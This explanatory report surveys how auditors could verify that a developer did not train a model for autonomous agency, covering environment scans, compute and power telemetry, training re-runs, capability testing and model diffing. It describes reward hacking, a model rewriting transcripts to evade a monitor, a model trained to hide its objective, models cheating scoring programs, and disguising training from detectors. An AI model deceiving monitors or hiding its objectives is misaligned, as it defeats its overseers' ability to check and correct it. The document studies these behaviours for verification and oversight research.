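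Outside reviewers can check only what the developer shows them. When the evaluation group METR wrote its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it the unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions. Some answers resolved METR's objections, while others revealed new problems. For example, Anthropic told METR privately that one of its sabotage tests had methodological flaws, which made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the other experiments.

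### Why agency is harder to scan for

A program can check whether a grader responds to the chain of thought. Redwood Research suggests taking random episodes, changing only the chain of thought, and running the grader again. If the score changes by more than it does between identical runs, the grader is using the reasoning.

An auditor could adapt this test to look for interactive episodes. The auditor would replay an episode, change the model's first output, and see whether anything the model receives later changes as a result. Later inputs would usually change in a software sandbox, but not in a mathematics environment without tools. Web pages and simulated users vary from run to run, so the auditor would have to compare the altered replays with unaltered ones.

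This would test only the central part of the working definition. Agent transcripts in fine-tuning data have no live environment to replay. Someone would also have to judge whether the developer had singled out transcripts in a web scrape, and a replay would not show why the developer included single-answer software patches.

Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran a scan that depended on judgement. It assessed whether each environment encouraged the model to pursue goals far beyond the task, and whether gaining resources or influence would help the model earn a high reward. No environment scored highly, and staff who read the highest-scoring ones saw nothing concerning.

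METR examined a similar scan for Opus 4.6 and wanted Anthropic to reword the prompt to ask more explicitly what the scoring function rewarded. The wording can affect whether a scan finds that an environment encourages power-seeking, and the same would be true of a scan for environments that train agency. The Opus 4.6 scan had also failed to run on 4% of environments, but Anthropic had people check these briefly, which substantially reduced METR's uncertainty. Without such a check, an agentic environment could easily be missed when that many are left unscanned.

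An auditor can at least measure how often a scanner misses known examples. Anthropic tested a key part of its RL monitoring on realistic cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task. The monitoring flagged about 90% of the cases often enough for them to count as severe. It missed one because the environment's prompt described the exploit as permitted. A scanner for agency might similarly accept an environment because it is described as a reasoning exercise.

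Deliberate concealment is harder to detect. Anthropic had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts that the monitor had reliably flagged, giving it up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning. About 40% of the tested hacks then fell below the threshold for a severe issue. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard for its own purposes, because it doesn't train models against the monitor. But a developer hiding agentic training could do much the same by disguising its environments and running the scanner on them until they passed. So auditors would need to keep some of their scanning methods secret from the developer.

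## Compute and training-run records

A developer can omit a training environment from its inventory, but training in that environment still has to run on chips, which are easier to count than files. An auditor can therefore also check a commitment not to train for agency by working out what the developer's chips were doing and whether any forbidden training could have fit into the unexplained time.

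### Proving a negative by exhaustion

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which gives it 300,000 chip-days of capacity in a 30-day month. If the auditor verifies permitted jobs that used 297,000 of those chip-days, any undeclared job used at most the other 3,000. More generally, if C is the total capacity and V is the capacity that verified jobs used, undeclared work U can be no larger than the difference:

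U ≤ C − V

The auditor doesn't have to find a forbidden job or know what one would look like. But the amount of unexplained chip time has to be small, which is hard to achieve in practice. Chips break down, wait for data and stand unused between jobs, and all of that time counts as unexplained unless the auditor can show that the chips were idle.

Baker and colleagues divide each of their two tasks into two parts. To check declared computing, the auditor has to confirm that declared jobs produced the models the developer says they did, and that those models and their data have the required properties. To rule out undeclared computing, the auditor has to confirm that the known data centres ran nothing else and that no hidden data centres exist. An auditor who reads the environments and training data can check only the required properties. Computing records are meant to cover the rest, through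 a chain of five steps.

The auditor first needs to know how many chips there are. Aarne and Petrie propose tracking chips before and after production and keeping an international registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. They expect small amounts of unregistered computing to remain, but think governments could still control the most powerful models. They note that breaking a rule about fine-tuning might take only a few compromised chips, while breaking a rule about developing a model would take many. Agentic training can be as small as a fine-tuning job, so unregistered chips are a bigger problem for this commitment than for a limit on model size.

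The developer then logs every job: which chips it used, when it ran, what weights and data went in, and what weights came out.

Unless that log is tied to the hardware, the developer could write it afterwards. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing any part of the file changes the hash, and the file cannot be recovered from the hash. If the chips, or devices attached to them, send hashes to the auditor while the jobs run, the developer can keep its data private but cannot rewrite it later.

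Next, the auditor uses trusted computers to re-run a sample of the logged work and check that the stated inputs produce the stated outputs. Finally, the auditor hashes the released model's weights and compares the hash with the one recorded at the end of the last declared job. Without this comparison, a developer could fully and accurately document one model's training but release a different model.

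Nobody has put the full chain into practice. Baker and colleagues think people could probably get round the technical parts until research advances substantially. Their proposal also covers only large-scale computing, which they define as using thousands of AI chips for several months.

### Telling training from other work

Developers use many of their chips for inference, which means running a finished model, usually for customers. An auditor needs to know whether a job logged as inference was really training. Inference only passes data forwards through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and an update that changes the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a text takes roughly three times as much energy as processing it during inference.

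In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether this difference shows up in readings that AI chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They took nine readings a second apart on nine models of graphics processing unit (GPU), the usual kind of AI chip. Their 1,404 runs included training, inference and unrelated work such as video rendering. A classifier built from these readings distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. On undisguised work, it was at least 99.4% accurate even for a GPU model missing from its training data. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised training when the classifier's training data did not include that kind of disguise.

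The classifier also misclassified other work as training in 3.1% of cases. If 10,000 GPUs did nothing but inference, and the errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 300 of them in every half-minute window. An auditor would have to look for repeated alarms from the same group of chips.

A more basic problem is that the operator controls the software that reports the readings. Rahman and Tajdari's result depends on hardware that prevents tampering. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that such hardware doesn't exist yet, which is a reason to use the auditor's own sensors.

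In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in current during the weight update, which memory speed limits more than arithmetic does. They also recorded training disguised in four ways, and tested whether a classifier trained on three of the disguises could recognise the fourth. It recognised three of the four at least 99% of the time and the other 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule that detected the weight update raised the last figure to at least 98%.

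A single power meter for the whole building would be more practical than a probe on every GPU, which would take a lot of hardware. When thousands of chips train a model together, they compute at high power and then exchange results at lower power, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that tracks this cycle as it speeds up and slows down. In simulated five-minute traces, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of traces without such a run. The meter had to take at least two readings a second. Against the best disguise tested, the program caught 87% of runs within a day. In a small-scale test, that disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to reach the same result.

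The figures are promising, but they come from a simulation, and nobody has checked its model of inference against measurements from a real data centre. The program also identifies training only by its regular rhythm, and some large batches of inference could have a similar one.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a monitor that learned what the declared work looks like, rather than what training looks like, and flagged everything else. The 23.4 hours of recordings came from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million parameters. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of windows containing training. It also found all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

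This approach depends on a complete and honest recording of the declared work. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recording, the monitor flagged all of it as undeclared, though it is an ordinary part of inference. Other faults in the recording made the monitor miss training. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recording and regularly test the monitor on known training. An alarm means only that the work differed from the declaration. The monitor also flagged a training run in which the model learned nothing because every weight update was discarded.

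### How much hidden work a power meter can exclude

Exhaustion requires knowing how much computing took place, which classifying a job doesn't show. A power meter doesn't show it either, because the energy per operation varies with the data, the number format and the chip's settings. The same energy reading could therefore correspond to very different amounts of computing.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues worked out how much this uncertainty could conceal. Let h be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. The declared work costs between r_lo and r_hi of energy per operation, and hidden work costs at least r_hid. The power that the chip uses for everything except computing is uncertain by ΔP, and the chip's top speed is F. The largest amount of hidden work that the meter cannot exclude, as a share of the chip's capacity, is then the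 smaller of

[h × (r_hi − r_lo) + ΔP / F] / r_hid and (1 − h) × γ

The left-hand expression is the energy the auditor cannot attribute to declared work, converted into operations. The right-hand expression is the time the declared work leaves free, and γ allows for number formats that run faster than the declared one.

On NVIDIA's A100 GPU, declared work used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule), and the least energy-intensive hidden work used 0.51. ΔP was 41.2 watts, F was 312 trillion operations a second, and γ was 2. If the declared work uses 42% of capacity, both expressions come to about 1.16. The auditor therefore couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's full capacity in the declared format.

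This is a worst case, and real hardware may not be able to reach it. In an experiment, though, the researchers fit in hidden work equal to 41% of capacity without exceeding the energy that honest work could have used. The bound falls as the auditor learns more.

| What the auditor knows, each row adding to the one above | Hidden work not excluded, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Energy used, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
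| Energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as two realistic language-model workloads | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its background power was higher | 0.059 |

The bound drops to 0.34 only if the auditor knows the chip's clock speed during the original job, which no deployable method can currently measure from outside. Otherwise, re-running the work leaves the bound at about 1. The measurements also cover only one type of chip, and Kimpson and colleagues don't extend the formula to a whole data centre. A power meter can support other evidence, but for now it is a poor basis for concluding that nothing else ran.

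### Recording the traffic

An auditor could instead record what enters and leaves the data centre. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose devices that would intercept and hash all traffic on every cable to the outside world. The auditor would receive only the hashes, but could later pick some at random and require the developer to submit the original data to a secure facility, which would check it without revealing the contents.

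If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much traffic there was, by the same formula as for sampling episodes. The design has not been built yet, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

Traffic records could be especially useful for detecting some kinds of agentic training. DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained on search tasks with a real search engine. A job like that would send a stream of queries out of the data centre, which would be hard to explain if the developer had declared the job as mathematics. Training on software repair is less visible from outside because the sandbox can be in the same data centre as the model. A recording device would have to be on the internal network, between the GPUs and the sandbox servers, where it could record each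 command and its output. Those records would be direct evidence of an interactive episode. Cankaya and colleagues plan to study devices on the internal network, but mainly to capture data passing between AI chips.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya, argues that compute totals are not enough to verify detailed rules. The number of operations used for a model, or the split of a data centre's time between training and inference, reveals little about whether the developer used an approved model for an approved purpose. The draft therefore calls for evidence that identifies every forward pass of every model, ideally for less than 1% of the cost of the monitored hardware. A ban on agentic training needs similarly detailed evidence, since permitted and forbidden training can use the same number of operations.

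### Re-checking a training run

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a training record that outsiders could check. AI chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they were working on, and the developer would keep a training transcript, a full record of the data, code, settings and saved versions of the model. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a sample of chips and ask the developer for a transcript that explained them. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) developed ways to check the transcript itself. One requires the developer to commit in advance to the random numbers used in training. In another, an auditor tests whether the declared data was used at the declared point in training, which is possible because a model briefly fits recently seen data unusually well.

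To check a transcript, the auditor starts from one saved version of the model, repeats the recorded training, and checks whether the result matches the next saved version. If the developer declared mathematics data for that segment but used agentic data, the results should differ. The auditor also receives the segment's training data, which power measurements don't provide, and can look for interactive episodes in it.

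Re-running every segment to check a transcript takes as much computing as the original training. If a transcript has 10,000 segments and one is false, re-running 100 at random gives only a 1% chance of catching it. Cankaya notes that a check can deter cheating without being certain to catch it, provided the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. With a 1% chance, the penalty would have to be more than 100 times the gain.

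RL is harder to re-run than ordinary training because the model generates its own training data. It chooses tokens partly at random, and a tiny rounding difference can change one token and then everything after it. An auditor could instead take the logged episodes as given and check that they produce the recorded weight update. The auditor would also check how probable the logged answers were for the model at that stage, since very improbable ones might have come from another source.

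Re-checking an RL run from its records should work better for reasoning training than for agentic training. An auditor can recompute the score of a mathematics answer, but may be unable to reproduce an agentic episode that includes a web page that has since changed or a reply from a simulated user. Training by a developer that kept its commitment not to train for autonomous agency should therefore be easier to verify than training by a rival that did train for it. No one appears to have published an attempt to re-check a frontier RL run in this way.

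Confidential computing could reduce how much the auditor has to re-run or see. It runs a program in a protected part of a chip whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The chip signs a statement of which program it ran, and the auditor checks the signature. Some versions are already common, but Baker and colleagues warn of unsolved technical problems and untrustworthy suppliers, and say developers might have to replace insecure chips. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial hardware at all. A national regulator checking a domestic company might accept more risk, but would still have to read the program to learn whether it trained an agent.

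A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a computation was correct that reveals nothing about the data. A developer could use one to prove that a particular dataset produced a particular model without showing either to the auditor. Generating such proofs takes far too much computation for frontier training. Kaizen, a system published in 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters, on a batch of 16 examples. Frontier models have thousands of times as many parameters and train for many thousands of steps on much larger batches. Cankaya treats such proofs as an option for later, if they mature. Even if proofs became fast enough, the auditor would still need some way to establish that the hidden dataset contained no interactive episodes.

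### What RL looks like from outside

RL alternates between generating answers, which is inference, and updating the weights. Generating a token takes about two operations for each parameter the model uses, and training on it takes about six. If the developer trains on every generated token once, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. It can take up a much larger share of the time, because its speed depends on how fast the chip can read its memory. A chip running RL could therefore look, for minutes at a stretch, as though it were serving customers. If the developer uses separate chips for generation and updates, the generation chips might never show signs of training.

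None of the detection studies lists an RL run among its workloads. All of Gargiulo and Kulp's training recordings were of fine-tuning, and each contained at least one complete weight update within five seconds. Kimpson and colleagues looked for a cycle of about one second in the building's power. The results may hold for the part of RL that updates weights, but no one has shown this.

Distinguishing agentic RL from reasoning RL is harder because both generate text and update weights in the same way. Any physical difference would have to come from the environment. Sandboxes run on CPUs, so agentic RL should use more CPU time. GPUs may sit idle while a tool or test suite runs. The model also has to read every tool output, which would interrupt long periods of writing with short periods of reading. Kimpson's monitor could distinguish reading from writing on a single GPU, so this last difference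 might be measurable.

These signs may not be reliable. A training system works on many episodes at once, so a GPU can stay busy with one episode while another waits for a tool. CPU load, like sandbox activity in the job logs, is ambiguous because some reasoning training also uses sandboxes for scoring, and agentic training with simulated tools puts the extra load on GPUs.

No published test appears to separate agentic RL from reasoning RL by physical measurement. A useful experiment would train one model on the same chips with both kinds of task, keep total tokens equal, and record GPU current, processor load and internal traffic. Kimpson's approach would suit this well, because inspectors could record declared reasoning RL as the reference and see whether the monitor flagged agentic RL as different.

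### How small a forbidden job can be

A common estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

For each token, the forward pass takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. Active parameters are those the model uses for a given token. In many large models, they are a small part of the total.

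The LIMI experiment, which improved an existing agent with 78 examples, makes a good test of how small agentic training can be. Its examples came to about 3.3 million tokens. The model, GLM-4.5, has 355 billion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. One pass through the data therefore takes

6 × 32 billion × 3.3 million ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁷ operations

The largest training run for which the research group Epoch AI had published an estimate by September 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 800 million times the LIMI figure. More recent runs may be larger. Repeated passes and the extra computation needed to process long texts could raise the LIMI figure tenfold or more, but it would still be a negligible share of a frontier developer's computing.

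The table below compares this with other amounts of computing. One A100 running at its top speed for a day performs about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ operations. Real jobs run more slowly.

| Computing | Operations | A100-days at top speed |
|---|---|---|
| LIMI, one pass | 6.3 × 10¹⁷ | 0.02 (34 minutes) |
| Kimi-Dev's mid-training, including its agentic material | 6.5 × 10²² | 2,400 |
| The unexplained 1% in the example of 10,000 chips | 8.1 × 10²² | 3,000 |
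| 1,000 chips for two months | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 60,000 |
| Epoch AI's largest estimate | 5 × 10²⁶ | 19 million |

If the 10,000 chips in the earlier example were A100s, an auditor who had accounted for 99% of their time couldn't rule out a job the size of Kimi-Dev's entire mid-training. Accounting for 99.9% would rule it out, unless the developer had spread the work over many months. To rule out one pass of LIMI, the auditor would have to account for more than 99.99999% of the month, and power measurements are far too imprecise for that. Even the lowest bound, 0.059, would leave room for more than two such passes a day on a single A100, if the chip's memory were large enough to hold GLM-4.5. Baker and colleagues' definition of large-scale computing would exempt both jobs.

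Exhaustion is therefore most useful against heavy agentic training, such as long RL runs or mid-training on hundreds of billions of tokens. For a short fine-tuning job, the auditor should start from the released model and work backwards. Fine-tuning on even 78 examples changes the weights, wherever the job runs, so their hash no longer matches that of the last declared version. The developer would have to declare another job to explain the change. Short fine-tuning jobs also take little compute to repeat, so the auditor could re-run all of them in full and keep random sampling for pretraining and long RL runs.

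## Testing the finished model

Agentic fine-tuning may use too little compute to appear in the computing records but still change the model's abilities. An auditor can therefore test the finished model as an agent and examine its internals for traces of its training. Tests give direct evidence of what the model can do but only indirect evidence of how it was trained.

### Finding the most a model can do

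Careless testing can make a strong agent look weak. Testers try to avoid this through elicitation, which takes several steps, each generally needing more access than the last.

Testers first choose long tasks whose steps must be done in sequence. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. A better example is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault. The tester only needs to be able to send the model prompts, but for an openly released model, METR also wants assurance that whoever runs it won't keep copies of METR's private tasks.

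The tester then puts the model in a scaffold. Without one, the model can describe the commands it would run but can't run them. METR chooses among several scaffolds, including the commercial coding programs Claude Code and Codex. The choice can matter a great deal. GLM-4.5, for example, did worse on some benchmarks in an unfamiliar command-line program than without it. This step requires the developer to allow long inputs and many calls to the model within one task.

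Tuning the prompts and the scaffold removes failures that have little to do with ability, such as the badly formatted commands that held back Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. METR tunes on a small set of tasks and measures on a larger, separate set, so that it doesn't tailor the set-up to the test. The tester has to read full records of failed attempts, preferably including the chain of thought.

Repeated attempts make the measured success rate less noisy. They also show what a user could achieve by running the model many times and keeping the best result. Qwen solved 11% of its benchmark problems in one attempt and 31% when one success in ten was enough. If all the problems had been equally hard and the attempts independent, ten attempts would have solved

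1 − (1 − 0.11)¹⁰ ≈ 69%

The real figure was much lower because the model failed some problems nearly every time. METR found a similar pattern with GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts help mainly with the mixed group. This step takes computing power and a high usage limit, but no deeper access.

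Finally, the tester can fine-tune the model on transcripts of agents at work, which nearly doubled Qwen's single-attempt score. This requires either the weights or a service through which the developer fine-tunes the model on the tester's data. It comes closer than any other test to showing what a customer or a thief could turn the model into.

Even without fine-tuning, METR's evaluations usually take at least one to two weeks. They involve about 1,000 runs, and staff have to check for runs in which the model cheated the scoring program or ran out of tokens. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, as saying that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release. That leaves little time for fine-tuning experiments.

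### Time horizons and their ceiling

METR summarizes its results as a time horizon. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, which one can write as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model should succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

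A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works alone for two hours. METR points out that agents usually take fewer actions than people, and often write in one go a program that a person would build gradually. A model that reasons well might therefore reach a fairly long horizon in only a few steps. An auditor should also record how many steps the successful attempts took and whether the model had to recover from surprises.

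METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its Time Horizon 1.1 task set. The set has 228 tasks, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). To find the upper limit of a model's ability, testers need tasks that it fails, and the best models now fail too few. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, for which METR's estimate was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

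METR published newer measurements on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The 16-hour warning dates from May and applies to the older tasks.

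The ceiling is less of a problem for an auditor than for someone forecasting AI progress, because the auditor mainly wants to know whether the model is a capable agent, and a threshold of a few hours is well within the range of the older tasks. A threshold of a few minutes would work poorly. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

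The human times are uncertain too. METR (2026) thinks that correcting for noise in them might lower the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, but can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of two hours could really be anywhere from 52 minutes to 4.6 hours. The rate at which horizons grew from one model to the next changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This suggests that comparing models on the same tasks, which is what an auditor most needs to do, is safer than relying on the number of hours.

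Results from different kinds of work are much harder to compare. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code to run finished models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data like this to estimate that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's measurements gives task lengths 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

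Naam attributes the difference to the messiness of real work, though some of the difference may come from how the times are measured. METR's professionals are new to each project, and an expert who knows the work can be much faster. If an auditor compared one model's score on METR's tasks with another's record inside a company, any gap between them might not come from their training. The auditor should give both models the same tasks, with the same scaffold and token limit.

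### Inferring training history from a score

Suppose that 95% of models trained for agency score high on such a test, and 50% of models trained only to reason do too. These numbers are invented, but they show how much a score can reveal. Let p be the auditor's estimate, before the test, of the probability that the developer trained the model for agency. Let a be the share of agency-trained models that score high, and b the share of reasoning-only models that do. By Bayes' rule,

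probability of agentic training after a high score = p × a / [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

For a low score, the formula uses 1 − a in place of a and 1 − b in place of b. If the auditor starts from even odds, a high score gives 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50), or about 66%. A low score gives 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50), or about 9%.

A low score changes the auditor's estimate far more than a high score does. A reasoning-only model is ten times as likely as an agency-trained model to score low, while an agency-trained model is only 1.9 times as likely as a reasoning-only model to score high. This result depends heavily on b, the share of reasoning-only models that become good agents anyway.

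| Reasoning-only models that score high | Probability of agentic training after a high score | Probability after a low score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 66% | 9% |
| 90% | 51% | 33% |
| 95% | 50% | 50% |

If reasoning training rarely produces agency, both high and low scores on the test are informative. If it nearly always does, a high score is almost uninformative, and at 95% the test is useless. The experiments suggest that b is low for smaller models, since reasoning alone transferred poorly to action. Nobody knows b for frontier models, so a regulator can't yet say which row of the table applies.

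The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. An auditor who has already checked good records might put the probability of agentic training at 10%. With b at 50%, a high score would raise this only to about 17%. That might justify rechecking the records, but it would be a poor basis for a penalty.

Fine-tuning the model to elicit its capability also changes the calculation. Kimi-Dev needed only about 100 agent transcripts, so fine-tuning could raise b sharply. If it raised b to 90% and a to 99%, a high score would leave the probability that the developer had trained the model for agency at 52%. A low score would be unusual, but it would put that probability at about 9%. Fine-tuning thus gives the tester a better estimate of the model's capability but can make a high score much weaker evidence of how it was trained, so the tester should record the score both before and after fine-tuning.

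A low score is only this informative if nearly all agency-trained models score high, which assumes their training was extensive and successful. A developer might have trained a model on only a hundred poorly chosen transcripts. If 55% of such models scored high, and b were 50%, a low score would reduce the probability of agentic training from 50% to 47%. A model may also underperform in tests. A low score can therefore support the claim that the developer didn't train the model heavily and successfully for agency, but the commitment also rules out lighter agentic training.

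### Learning speed

The auditor could also fine-tune the model on small batches of agent transcripts and measure how quickly it improves. A model already trained to act as an agent should presumably need fewer examples than one that wasn't.

A model that is good at reasoning may also learn quickly. Kimi-Dev did, though agentic mid-training may have helped. GLM-4.5 did too, but it was already an agent. An auditor couldn't tell from the speed of improvement alone which of the two had the longer history of agentic training.

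The learning curve could narrow the explanations. If a model's score jumps after five transcripts and then levels off, the examples probably taught it little more than the format of the commands. Five examples could hardly have taught it to recover from a failed software build, so it must have had most of that skill already. The skill could have come from pretraining, reasoning training or hidden agentic training. A slow climb over thousands of transcripts would suggest that the model lacked the skill at the start, or that it learns slowly in general.

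To interpret a curve, the auditor needs other models for comparison, ideally of similar size and reasoning ability and with known training histories. Earlier saved versions of the same model, like those used in the Kimi-Dev experiment, would be better. An auditor could ask for the versions from just before and just after a stage that the developer declared as mathematics training. If the later version learned to use tools much faster, the mathematics training might explain the difference, but the auditor would have reason to re-run that stage and read its data.

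This requires the weights of several versions, or a developer willing to fine-tune them under supervision. It would also miss agentic training done before the earliest version supplied.

### Anthropic's auditing game

Training can leave traces inside a model that its ordinary behaviour doesn't show. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a 2025 Anthropic test of how well auditors could find such traces. One group of researchers trained a model with a hidden objective, and four teams then had to find it without being told how the model had been trained.

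The hidden objective was to do whatever the model believed reward models would rate highly. Reward models imitate human judgements and provide the scores in some kinds of RL. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, even when it doesn't belong. They then used fine-tuning and RL to teach the model to exploit 47 of the biases. The model also began exploiting the other five, along with new ones that it read about in its prompts, so it had learned something more general than how to exploit those 47. The researchers also trained it not to reveal the objective when questioned.

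Three teams had access to the model and a representative sample of its training data, much as a developer's own auditors would, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

All the successful teams found the small part of the training data that described the biases. Their methods included aggressive questioning of the model and the use of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into features. Many of these features respond to a recognisable subject or kind of text. By looking for features that were highly active on particular documents, a team could find the suspicious documents. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, but Marks and colleagues concluded that a simpler search for documents with similar meanings would have worked too.

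This is encouraging for audits that include training data, but it is weaker evidence of what an auditor can learn from a model alone. An auditor with the complete data could search it for interactive transcripts to check for agentic training, and might not need to examine the model's internals. No team in the game faced the harder case, in which an auditor has the weights but suspects that the developer has withheld some of the data.

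Finding agentic training might also be harder than finding the hidden objective. Marks and colleagues warn that their game may have been unrealistically easy for teams with the data, because a small set of documents stated the relevant facts explicitly. They expect some techniques to work less well when a behaviour comes from more diffuse training, and an agent's skills may come from thousands of episodes that never describe those skills. But an auditor checking this commitment knows what to look for, which the four teams didn't.

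### Comparing a model with an earlier version

An auditor who has an earlier version of the model can compare the two versions to find what training changed. Researchers call this model diffing. It could help most with short fine-tuning jobs, which are the hardest to rule out from computing records.

One approach compares the internal activity of the earlier and later models on the same text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes training sparse autoencoders on the difference in activity. A feature found in the later model may not have come from the fine-tuning, because the earlier model might have had it too. The review describes checking this by training a sparse autoencoder in four stages: on the earlier model with ordinary data, the earlier model with the fine-tuning data, the later model with ordinary data, and the later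 model with the fine-tuning data. Features that appear only at the last stage probably came from the fine-tuning. But an auditor who suspects secret training doesn't have the fine-tuning data that this method requires.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) learns a shared set of features for both models and prioritises those that change between them. The researchers tested the method on ten models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, whose training had introduced narrow changes such as belief in false facts or a habit from a word-guessing game. It reliably found internal features that caused the new behaviour.

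Other methods compare the probabilities that the two models assign to each possible next token, which requires less access. *Diff Mining* (2026) finds that small shifts in these probabilities can reveal what a model was fine-tuned to do, even on text unrelated to the new behaviour. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska et al., 2026) recovered specific invented facts from such probabilities without using the weights. It reports that the leading method based on internal activity describes the subject of the fine-tuning only vaguely.

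For this commitment, a vague description of the training data might be enough, because the auditor doesn't need to reconstruct a transcript word for word. A strong sign that the data was full of terminal commands and tool calls would justify a closer look. Brzozowski and colleagues also recovered a fictional person repeatedly invented by the language model that wrote their training data. If a developer trained a model on another agent's transcripts, that agent's habits of wording might leave a similar trace.

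None of these studies appears to have tested whether model diffing can detect agentic training, and this may be difficult. Most of their test models learned one narrow thing, whereas a developer might mix agent transcripts with millions of other examples. RL may also change a model less than imitation does, as it did in Huan and colleagues' mathematics experiment. Even a clear change could come from non-agentic training, since training a model to write software patches in a single answer might strengthen many of the same features as training an agent to repair software.

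The auditor also needs the right earlier version of the model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which looks for hidden behaviours triggered by a secret phrase, relies on the original model often being public. A frontier developer may never release its original model, so the auditor would have to ask for it. If the developer supplied a version saved after the agentic training, both versions would have the skill and the comparison might show nothing unusual. To guard against this, the auditor would have to check the supplied weights against a hash recorded during training.

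To test this method, researchers could train one copy of a model on mathematics, one on single-answer patches and one on full agentic episodes, then ask auditors who don't know which is which to identify the agentic copy by comparing each with the original model. They would need to repeat the test with agentic data making up 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the training, because a method that works only on purely agentic training would miss the small jobs that are least likely to appear in the other records.

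## Who checks, and what they are allowed to see

Most checks on a commitment not to train a model for autonomous agency, such as reading the training environments or comparing saved versions of the model, need material that only the developer holds. What an outsider can confirm therefore depends on what the developer agrees, or is legally required, to show. The table compares four positions from which someone could check.

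| Position | Environment inventory | Training logs and episodes | Weights | Staff | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
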